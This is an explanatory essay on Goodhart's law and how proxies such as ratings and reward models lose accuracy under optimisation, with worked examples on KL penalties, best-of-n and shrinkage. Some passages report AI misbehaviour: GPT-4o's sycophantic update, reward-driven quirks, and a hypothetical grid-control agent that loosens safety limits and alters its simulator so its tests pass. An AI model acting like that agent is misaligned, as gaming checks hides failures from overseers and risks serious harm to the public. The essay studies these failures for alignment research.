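# How a proxy loses accuracy when it is optimised, and how much weight it should then get

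## What does it mean for a proxy to lose accuracy when it is optimised?

A proxy is a quantity that people can measure or learn and that they use in place of the thing they care about, the target. Shoppers use star ratings because they cannot test every kettle. Central banks use monetary statistics, and companies that build chatbots use scores that stand in for human approval. Each of these proxies works because it correlates with its target. But people usually establish that correlation before they start relying on the proxy, and relying on it tends to weaken the correlation. This effect is called Goodhart's law, after a British economist, and it occurs in statistics, economics, public policy and machine learning. A proxy that loses accuracy with use may still be very useful, which makes it hard to decide how far to follow it.

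### Stars and thumbs

With star ratings, the target is how well a product performs and the proxy is its average rating from users. Bart de Langhe, then a marketing professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, and his colleagues compared Amazon ratings with the results of objective product tests. According to CU Boulder (2016), the higher-rated of two products did better in the tests only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That percentage is one way to measure a proxy's accuracy, meaning how well it predicts the target on a stated set of cases. The same ratings can be more or less accurate depending on the cases. For pairs more than a star apart, the figure rises to about 65%, as The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews and ratings* reports. Optimisation also changes the cases, so it can change a proxy's accuracy.

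A shopper who compares two kettles and buys the one with more stars puts little optimisation pressure on the ratings. If she sorts five thousand kettles by stars and buys the top one, she puts a lot of pressure on them, because she has pushed her choice far towards high values of the proxy. She also has to decide how much the stars should count against price, brand and a friend's advice. This share is the weight, w, which runs from 0 (she ignores the stars) to 1 (she considers nothing else). Accuracy decay is the fall in the proxy's accuracy as the pressure or the weight increases.

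The AI case has the same parts. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the training. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely, so the choice of signals and "their relative weighting" shape how the model behaves. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Clicks are a decent proxy for whether an answer helped, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which until then had held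 sycophancy in check. On that account, giving clicks more weight was enough to make them a problem, even if the clicks themselves had not changed. OpenAI did not blame the clicks alone, since the same update also changed memory and the freshness of the data. The trial with real users before launch looked fine, but thumbs were among the things it measured, so that result is only limited reassurance.

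### What Goodhart meant

Goodhart's law began as an observation about money by Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England. Around 1970 the Bank's economists had equations that predicted how much money people would hold, given their incomes and the interest rate. One of those economists judged the equations accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* quoted that judgement and re-examined it in the light of more recent experience. The Bank also used the stability of such equations as one argument for replacing its direct limits on lending with control through interest rates, which it did in 1971. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equations predicted. Goodhart attributed much of this to the policy change itself, which had led banks to compete for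 deposits. The equation for narrow money still worked. He noticed a similar pattern in other countries, where the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure.

In 1975 Goodhart turned this into a half-joking footnote: any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Most people know a later slogan, which Lambert also quotes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means the proxy that people aim at. The slogan is catchier but less useful. Taken literally, it means that a measure goes from good to bad in one step, after which the only sensible weight would be zero. Goodhart's "tend to" allows for a decline that happens over time, at some rate.

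Goodhart's wording doesn't say why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the target plus noise, so picking a high proxy value also picks high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- Extremal: extreme proxy values lie in territory where the relationship that held for ordinary cases no longer holds, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.
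- Causal: the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link, as when someone builds so many windmills on a windy site that the windmills slow the wind.
- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, exploit the proxy. The stock example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

One failure can fit more than one of these descriptions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a scoring model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Optimising against it makes the answers longer but no better. The paper classes this failure as causal, but adds that in its experiments the failure would look much like a regressional one.

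### Selection and response

A coarser division is more useful for setting a weight. In selection, the optimiser picks out cases where the proxy was already too high. In response, the people behind the data change what they do because somebody is using the proxy. One way to tell them apart is to draw a product at random from the whole catalogue and check how well its rating predicts its quality. Under pure selection, the rating predicts quality as well as it did before, and the problem is confined to the top of the list. If people have responded to the proxy's use, the random product's rating has become worse evidence too.

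OpenAI has documented a nearly pure case of selection. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models developed a habit of using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. Training made high-scoring answers more likely, so it reinforced this quirk without anyone gaming the signal. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers outside that personality, and a search of later training data found many more mentions of the creatures.

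Leaving something out is enough to make a proxy lose accuracy under selection, even if the proxy has no quirks. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a recommendation system whose designer cares about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are finite, the squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

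Suppose the system starts at 1 on each of the two counted attributes and 7 on each of the other two, for a true value of 16. Moving resources to the counted pair raises the true value at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. If the shift continues until the uncounted pair reaches zero, the counted pair ends at about 7.1 each and the true value falls to 14.1, below where it started, while the proxy rises from 2 to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own runs, optimisation eventually left the true value below its starting point whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

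A proxy can also lose accuracy because people respond to its use. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied sellers who bought reviews for their Amazon products through Facebook. The products' average rating and number of reviews rose briefly. Once the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, particularly for young products. The researchers conclude that mostly low-quality products use fake reviews. They also found that manipulating the rating has a large effect on sales. Sellers have this incentive only because buyers put weight on ratings. If buyers ignored them, nobody would pay to fake them, and the ratings would be more accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this pattern with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

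Correcting for the two causes takes different information. *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional kind seemingly the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes", meaning that someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can mark down high scores in advance. Old data are enough for that if they cover the region the optimiser is moving into, but in the extremal case they don't. When the cause is response, old data are suspect everywhere, because they were collected when nobody had a reason to cheat. The division isn't perfectly clean, though, because optimising can also change conditions without anyone responding, as when windmills slow the wind.

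### Reward models, KL divergence and best-of-n

Much of the recent measurement of accuracy decay comes from work on language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers train a network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and it then gives any answer a numerical score. That score is the proxy, and the target is what people would approve of on reflection.

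Developers can use the score in two ways. One is to train the language model further so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this would push the model towards whatever the reward model scores highest, so developers subtract a penalty and maximise

average score − λ × KL divergence.

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the answers the trained model now gives. If nothing has changed, the KL divergence is zero. If the model now always gives an answer that it used to give 2% of the time, it is the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.9. The KL coefficient λ is the penalty per unit of KL divergence, so a lower λ means a higher effective weight on the reward model.

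The other way, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged. The system draws n answers, scores them all and keeps the top one, so a larger n means more optimisation pressure. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically shifts the distribution of answers much further from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n does.

He also distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model scores higher on new prompts too, but the score no longer measures what people hoped it would.

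### Three answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a simple example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the first two with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02. Their true values, which are the chances that a user would find them acceptable, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true value and 40% some irrelevant feature that happened to be favoured in the preference data. The scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third answer scores highest because it has a great deal of the irrelevant feature.

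This proxy is good on the answers the model ordinarily gives. It ranks the two common answers correctly, and its correlation with true value is 0.88. But the answer it scores highest is the worst of the three.

Training with the KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Putting in the numbers for several values of λ gives this:

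| λ | KL divergence | Share of third answer | Average score | Average true value | Correlation of score and true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.70 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | −1.00 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | −1.00 |
| towards 0 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | undefined |

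At first, optimising against the reward model shifts probability from the mediocre second answer to the good first one, as intended. By λ = 0.035, the second answer has almost no probability left. Further optimisation mainly shifts probability from the first answer to the third, because the reward model wrongly scores the third higher. Below a λ of roughly 0.008, the optimised model is worse than it was before optimisation.

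As 1/λ rises, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value among the answers the model currently gives. The average therefore peaks where the correlation reaches zero. Optimising the proxy further stops helping once the proxy is no longer accurate on those answers, however accurate it was on the original ones.

True value also rises and then falls under best-of-n. It averages 0.743 for a single draw and 0.844 for best-of-4, but from n = 19 onwards it is lower than for a single draw. With very many draws, the third answer nearly always appears, and it is selected whenever it does.

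Gans built the example as an illustration, and its three answers with one planted flaw can't be used to estimate how fast a real reward model loses accuracy. But whoever runs the training sees the average scores, which rise all the way down the table. In this example, some use of the proxy is better than none, but heavy use is worse than none. This raises the question of how much to use a proxy if it becomes less accurate with use.

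## Why does choosing the highest-scoring option make a proxy less accurate, and when should its weight fall?

If a proxy's only flaw is random noise, each option's score is its true value plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to that value. Even if nobody games the score and conditions don't change, whoever picks the highest-scoring option should expect it to be worth less than its score. The proxy's correlation with the target, which this section calls its accuracy, is also much lower among the top options than among all of them. Yet the right weight on the score stays the same however many options the chooser compares. Whether the weight should fall depends on the shape of the errors, and the correlation gives very little information about that shape.

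### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the true values of the options follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors follow another with the same mean and variance. The scores then have a variance of 2. If an option scores 3, what is it worth? The score is the sum of two independent quantities with identical distributions, so on average each accounts for half of it, and the best estimate is 1.5. For normal variables in general,

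best estimate of target = mean + w × (score − mean), with w = var(target) / (var(target) + var(error)).

Statisticians call w a shrinkage weight because it pulls a score towards the mean. It is the slope of the line that best predicts the target from the proxy. This slope equals the covariance of the target and the proxy divided by the variance of the proxy. When the error is independent of the target, the covariance equals the variance of the target.

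If someone picks the highest-scoring of 100 options, the top score averages about 3.55, because the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51 and these scores are √2 times as spread out. The true value of the chosen option averages half its score, about 1.77. Someone who could see the true values would get 2.51 on average, so choosing by the noisy proxy achieves 71% of that.

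*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this kind of disappointment. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, but less than the original article reported. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published (Smith and Winkler, 2007). In that case, the analyst picks the best of the three options 73% of the time.

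The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is over-optimism about the choice, and that the choice itself may be perfectly good. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly notes that in randomised experiments, regret depends only on which option the experimenter selects, not on the estimate of its value. If every score is equally noisy, halving them all doesn't change the ranking.

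The weight matters when the score is compared with something else, such as a cost. If the top option costs 2.5, a score of 3.55 makes it look worth choosing, but it is worth only 1.77. Weights can also change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. With a target variance of 1, a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 gets a weight of 0.8 and an estimate of 2.4. A score of 4 with an error variance of 3 gets a weight of 0.25 and an estimate of 1. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system that searches for better language-model prompts, applies a separate weight of this kind to each change the system adopts. Chaining the raw gains gives an improvement of 29.4%, which the paper calls optimistically biased.

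In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model writes four new versions, a small test set scores them, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current version. To get a good measure of the target, Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on 600 other questions. With 16 test questions, the winner's real advantage over the average candidate in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. They then estimated the shrinkage weight from the loop's own data. Applying it reduced the error in the winners' average advantage from 5.0 percentage points to 0.6 or less, but an estimate from a single run was imprecise. A larger test set reduces the error variance, so its scores should get more weight.

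### Lower correlation, same weight

The table continues the example in which both variances are 1. Its fourth column gives the correlation among the top tenth of all options, the top hundredth and so on.

| Options compared (n) | Average top score | Average true value of the top scorer | Correlation within the top 1/n of scores | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 (all options) | 0.5 |
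| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 0.5 |

A correlation depends on how much the scores vary as well as on how the target responds to them. The variance of the scores is 2 among all options but only about 0.19 within the top 1%, because every score there is high. The target's variance falls much less, from 1 to 0.55. The correlation within the top 1% is the slope times the scores' standard deviation divided by the target's, or 0.5 × 0.44 / 0.74, which is about 0.30. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. For example, entrance scores can predict grades poorly among students at a selective university, partly because nearly all of them scored well. That poor prediction is not a good reason for the university to stop using the scores to choose among applicants.

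Choosing by score doesn't change the slope, because it affects which scores appear but not what an option with a given score is worth. Suppose an auditor looks only at the top 1%, finds a correlation of 0.30 and cuts the weight from 0.5 to 0.2. The buyer would then value the best of 100 options at 0.71 when it is worth 1.77, and would refuse it at a price of 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that with normal variables the correlation between proxy and target among the top scores goes to zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the target keeps rising without limit while the correlation vanishes. The useful measure for setting a weight is how much the target rises with the score in the range where the choice will fall. With normal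 variables, this rate of increase is the same at every score, which makes the case unusually favourable.

### Four proxies with the same correlation

Change the example so that each option is either good, with a true value of +1, or bad, with a true value of −1, and the two are equally common. The target's variance is still 1. Now take four proxies whose errors all average zero and all have a variance of 1 overall. Each has a correlation of 0.71 with the target, and for each the best straight-line weight over all options is 0.5, so the usual summary statistics can't tell them apart. They differ in how often very large errors occur and in which options get them. Bayes' rule gives the average true value of an option at each score:

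| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Power-law error | Normal error, twice as spread out on bad options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.65 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.38 | −1.00 |

The second to fourth columns differ in their tails, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. To score 10, an option must be either good with an error of 9 or bad with an error of 11. Under the normal distribution, an error of 11 is nearly 500 million times less likely than one of 9, so the option is almost certainly good. Under the Laplace distribution, an error 2 units larger is always about 17 times less likely, so beyond a score of 1, a higher score doesn't make the option any more likely to be good. The power-law column uses a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom,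 rescaled to a variance of 1. Under it, an error of 11 is only 2.2 times less likely than one of 9, so a score of 10 is weak evidence that the option is good. By a score of 100, the average true value is down to 0.04, close to that of an option picked at random.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved the general version of this pattern in *Whether or Where?*, for targets with an upper limit and errors independent of the target. As the number of options grows, the chosen option's target value approaches the best possible value if the error is normal, and levels off below that if the error is Laplace. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, the chosen option's target value eventually falls back to the average of all options.

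The difference is larger when the target has no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers what happens when every option scoring above a threshold is accepted and the threshold keeps rising. If the errors are independent of the target and their tail falls off faster than any exponential, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the target's own tail is sufficiently lighter, the average returns to that of an unselected option, even though the scores keep rising.

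How the error's tail compares with the target's matters as much as the error's tail alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when both tails follow power laws and the target's is heavier, the correlation between proxy and target among top scores approaches 1. If a few start-ups are worth thousands of times more than the rest, an enormous valuation may be good evidence of a start-up's worth, even from a sloppy valuer.

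When the error has a heavier tail than the target, the weight on extra score should fall as the score rises, rather than being cut from 0.5 to a lower constant. In the power-law column, a score between 1 and 2 is excellent evidence and should count for a lot, but beyond about 1.4, each extra point lowers the estimate. A chooser could ignore any score above that level, or look at fewer options so that extreme scores seldom come up. For nearly perfect proxies with power-law error and a bounded target, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of options than roughly the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the target's. With a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the best 14%. The rule makes little sense for the proxy in the table, where the ratio is 1, because it would mean keeping every option even though moderate selection helps.

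A KL penalty can also fail under heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a language model can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence. With the power-law error from the table, suppose the model raises the chance of scoring above a million to 1 in 100,000. That raises the average score by more than 10 for a KL divergence of about 0.0003, while the average true value barely changes. Training might not find such a model, though, and Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely grow together in practice. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose penalising Rényi divergence, a relative of KL divergence that rises more steeply when very rare answers become much more common. They also show that best-of-n limits the growth of the score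 under a broad family of heavy tails, though that family excludes power laws.

### Do real proxies have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with one. The scores mostly looked normal, and one ambiguous result, on random strings, was also consistent with light tails. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but the inputs they found scored only modestly higher and were so improbable that a model would incur a large KL penalty for producing them even 1% of the time. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in those two models. Heavy optimisation should never be harmful when errors are light-tailed and independent of the target, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that true quality falls when optimisation goes far enough.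 Kwa and colleagues attribute that fall to real errors not being independent of the target.

The last column of the table shows how a proxy can fail when its errors depend on an option's quality. The errors are normal, with light tails, and average zero for both good and bad options, but they are twice as spread out for bad ones. To score 5, a good option needs an error more than six standard deviations from the mean, while a bad option needs one less than five standard deviations from it. Almost all of the very highest scores therefore belong to bad options. A reward model would have this flaw if it scored correct solutions consistently and wrong ones erratically.

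Only a large search causes trouble here, because only about one option in 1,300 scores above 3 and about one in two million scores above 5. But true value can start to fall in smaller searches. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with errors widest on the worst options, true value clearly peaked and then fell within 512 options in four of six settings. In the worst setting, the chosen option ended up with a lower true value than a random pick. Even in a setting where true value fell, the proxy ranked options correctly up to 83% of the time.

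Kwa and colleagues give an even simpler example. The target is normal with variance 1, and the score's error has variance 4 for options within one standard deviation of the mean and is zero for the others. The proxy is perfect on the best and worst options, but the highest scores come from mediocre options with large positive errors. As the threshold rises, the gain from selection goes to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which the target falls without limit as selection intensifies. The error has the same mean and variance at every value of the target, but its tails are heaviest for the worst options.

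Some kinds of dependence are much easier to spot. If target and error are jointly normal with covariance c, the calculation by Majka and El-Mhamdi implies a weight of

w = (var(target) + c) / (var(target) + var(error) + 2c).

With a target variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the weight is −0.25, so the chooser ought to prefer low scores. But that proxy has a correlation of −0.35 with the target over all options, so anyone who checked it on ordinary data would reject it. Dependence between the error and the target is dangerous when the proxy still looks accurate in ordinary cases.

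It is therefore important to check true values near the top of the scores. Gui and colleagues point out that with best-of-64, the chosen answer comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, so a fault confined to that 1% can spoil the results while hardly changing an average over all answers. Their test subtracts the average true value of all answers from that of the top-scoring answers. If the result is negative on one half of the data, they cap the number of answers to choose from and check on the other half whether the cap helps. On public data covering five tasks and many reward models, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. The test predicted where a cap would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did, so the case for replacing ranking accuracy with this test is weak.

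Those data had only 32 answers per prompt, and Gui and colleagues proved that no finite pool can show that selection stays safe beyond the pool's own size. In their simulations, when the error followed a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, true value was still rising at 512 options, although it provably comes back down eventually. In a separate experiment with 256 answers to each maths problem, one reward model did well when given both the question and the answer. When it was given only the answer, correctness peaked at best-of-4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at best-of-256.

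### When good options are rare

A proxy can also mislead when few of the options are real improvements. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, and the average rewrite made it worse. The shrinkage formula accounts for this if it shrinks scores towards the average true effect of a rewrite. Suppose rewrites change accuracy by −2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 4. The weight is then 4 / (4 + 16), or 0.2. A rewrite that appears to gain 3 points has an estimated true effect of −2 + 0.2 × (3 + 2), or −1. A rewrite is worth adopting only if its measured gain exceeds 8 points.

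That rule is optimal for a single decision if its assumptions hold. But in a study with preregistered hypotheses, Hu and Tang found that over whole runs, a rule calibrated this way did no better than keeping whatever scored best. One possible reason is that their loops reused the same test questions every round. The current version had usually been kept partly because of luck on those questions, so a new version already had to beat an inflated score.

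When success is all or nothing, a constant weight can be badly wrong. If one option in a thousand is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, an option that scores exactly 1 has less than a 1% chance of being a success, because there are so many duds that some reach that score by chance. The odds become even at a score of about 2.2, and at 3 the option has a 96% chance of being a success. The score should therefore get almost no weight in the ordinary range and a great deal at the top, which is the reverse of the heavy-tailed case. More selection keeps helping here.

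### Choosing among very many outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an extreme case of rarity. An outcome in their model is an entire future course of events, so there are astronomically many. The designer has a true reward for every outcome but gives the agent only a proxy reward, fixed before anyone knows which outcomes the environment will make attainable. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the actions that maximise the expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about.

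Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two benchmarks. The first is the value of acting with no information. For example, a humanoid robot with a random, untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, so the world keeps roughly the value it already had. The second is the value of expertly maximising a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. They expect this to be far worse, because a very capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

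Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above that threshold:

information needed ≥ (1 / p) × D.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent aiming at a particular outcome can bring it about, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome has the highest average. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips. The first coin's chance of heads is the threshold, and the second's is roughly the value of maximising an arbitrary reward. If those are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The factor is 1/p because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. The agent goes down its list of outcomes from the highest proxy reward until it reaches one it can bring about, which takes about 1/p steps, so the proxy has to be right about a very long list of outcomes. If p is one in a billion,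 the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. A human comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so that would take at least 4 billion comparisons.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad can infer nothing about the next. The theorem also assumes that an outcome's true reward is unrelated to whether the agent can attain it. Real preferences have far more structure, and learned reward models are useful only because they can generalise from one case to another.

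Marklund and colleagues address the first assumption with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Rewards are the same within a group and independent between groups, and p is now the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p could still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. That may be true of some narrow groups. But if one broad group, such as "the power grid keeps running much as before", is acceptable and nearly always reachable, then p is close to 1 and the minimum in the example drops from billions of bits to about 4. How far the result applies to real agents depends heavily on whether p is tiny or close to 1, which the theorems don't determine.

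The agent in the theorems is also an extreme case, because it knows its environment and maximises without restraint. Marklund and colleagues prove that restraint can help. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some positive amount of optimisation pressure will do better than acting with no information. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires that among courses of action that look equally good in advance, some turn out better than others. The theorem shows that a suitable amount of pressure exists, but not how to find it for a proxy a developer already has.

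Developers can also revise a reward after seeing what it leads to, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o. The theorems leave out this kind of revision, which should make the designer's task much easier as long as mistakes show up early and people can undo them. In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulator tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer would see fewer outages and passing tests until a serious blackout. The theorems also leave open what happens when an agent stops learning before release, as many current systems do, since such an agent may no longer be maximising any reward.

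## How selfish should an agent be when its model of a person fails under use?

An agent that deals with a person has a harder problem than in the previous section, where nobody reacted to being scored, because she can respond to what it does. Its proxy is a human model, which learns from data to predict her next move. Because the predictions are imperfect, the agent may earn more by giving some weight to her payoff than by maximising its own predicted payoff, even if it has no interest in her welfare. Shapira and Azaria (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans*, derive a rule for how much weight to give it. The rule depends heavily on how fast the human model loses accuracy as the agent becomes more selfish, a rate they assumed rather than measured.

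One of their two test games takes place on a single-track road. A person and an agent start at opposite ends and have to swap places. Either can pull over into a second row to let the other pass, but can't move forward while there. A collision costs each of them 100 points, arriving earns 30, and every step before that costs 1. The agent uses the human model to plan its moves and maximises

w × its own payoff + (1 − w) × the person's payoff.

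With w = 1 the agent is selfish, with w = 0.5 it maximises the sum of the two payoffs, and with w = 0 it considers only the person's. The designer judges the agent only by the agent's own payoff, whatever the weight.

### Three formulas for the agent's return

The derivation uses four quantities:

- µ is the human model's one-step accuracy, meaning the share of the person's next moves that it predicts correctly. "Accuracy" has this sense throughout the section.
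- ρ is the correlation between the two players' total payoffs in games between people and agents.
- H is the highest return the agent could expect, given how people behave.
- L is a low return.

Shapira and Azaria assume that the selfish part of the objective earns H when the human model is right and L when it is wrong, or µH + (1 − µ)L on average. They assume that the part serving the person works perfectly, because she will adapt to the agent and help it pursue her own goals. The agent benefits from her success to the extent that their payoffs are correlated, so this part earns L + ρ(H − L). Combining the two gives the agent's true expected return:

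v = w × [µH + (1 − µ)L] + (1 − w) × [L + ρ(H − L)].

The formula is easier to read if the return is expressed as a fraction f of the way from L to H:

f = wµ + (1 − w)ρ.

H and L have dropped out, so they don't affect the best weight. The remaining expression is linear in w with slope µ − ρ, so no mixture is better than both extremes. If µ is greater than ρ, the agent should be completely selfish, and if µ is smaller, it should consider only the person's payoff.

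But Shapira and Azaria argue that the human model won't stay this accurate once an agent optimises against it. They assume that its accuracy falls as the agent moves away from serving the person. In their first attempt, accuracy is µ(1 − w), which gives

f = wµ(1 − w) + (1 − w)ρ.

A fully selfish agent then has a human model that is never right, and it earns only L. They considered it more realistic for accuracy to halve, so their final version uses µ(1 − w/2):

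f = wµ(1 − w/2) + (1 − w)ρ.

The slope of this curve is µ − µw − ρ, which is zero when

w = 1 − ρ/µ.

At w = 0, a little selfishness gains µ and loses ρ, just as it did when accuracy was fixed. But each further increase in w also makes the human model less accurate for the whole selfish part, so the gain shrinks to zero. Azaria (2022) writes in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* that a higher correlation allows the agent to be more altruistic, and a more accurate human model allows it to be more selfish.

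### Other rates of decline

Nothing in the argument requires accuracy to halve. Suppose instead that it falls to µ(1 − kw), where k is the fraction of its accuracy that the human model loses when the agent is fully selfish. The return is then

f = wµ(1 − kw) + (1 − w)ρ,

with slope µ − 2kµw − ρ, and the best weight is

w = (1 − ρ/µ) / (2k), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

With k = 1/2, this is the 2022 rule. With k = 1, the best weight is half what it is under that rule, provided neither weight is capped at 0 or 1. As k approaches zero, the formula goes above 1 if µ is greater than ρ, so the agent should be completely selfish, as in the fixed-accuracy case. If ρ is at least as large as µ, the best weight is zero for every k.

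The general formula also connects the 2022 rule with an older one. In *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (2021), Shapira and Azaria used

w = (1 − ρ)/2,

which contains no accuracy term. It is what the general formula gives for k = 1 and µ = 1. On this reading, the older rule describes a human model that starts out perfect and is useless by the time the agent is fully selfish. This link is a reconstruction, not Shapira and Azaria's own account of the older rule.

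The two rules disagree most clearly when the payoffs are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), where the old rule gives a weight of 0.5 and the new one a weight of 1. Serving the person then earns the agent only L, so all its gains come from the selfish part, which is worth µw(1 − kw). If full selfishness halves accuracy (k = 0.5), this value keeps rising until w = 1. If full selfishness reduces accuracy to zero (k = 1), it peaks at w = 0.5, because beyond that point the agent loses more from worse predictions than it gains from extra selfishness. The value of µ doesn't affect either peak, so k alone determines whether the agent should put half its weight on someone whose success does nothing for it.

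A developer could measure k by having a fully selfish agent play with people and checking how often the human model predicts the people's moves. If its accuracy fell from 85% to 60%, k would be about 0.29. Shapira and Azaria set k to 1/2 without reporting such a measurement, and describe the rule as giving "what we believe to be the optimal trade-off".

### The weight in the road game

For the road game, Shapira and Azaria report a weight of 0.13, which they attribute to a high correlation between the players' payoffs (ρ) and a human model of "relatively low" accuracy (µ). Both values can be calculated from the weight, because the 2021 rule also gave 0.13. That rule sets the weight to (1 − ρ)/2, so ρ = 0.74. The new rule sets it to 1 − ρ/µ, so µ = 0.74/0.87, or about 0.85.

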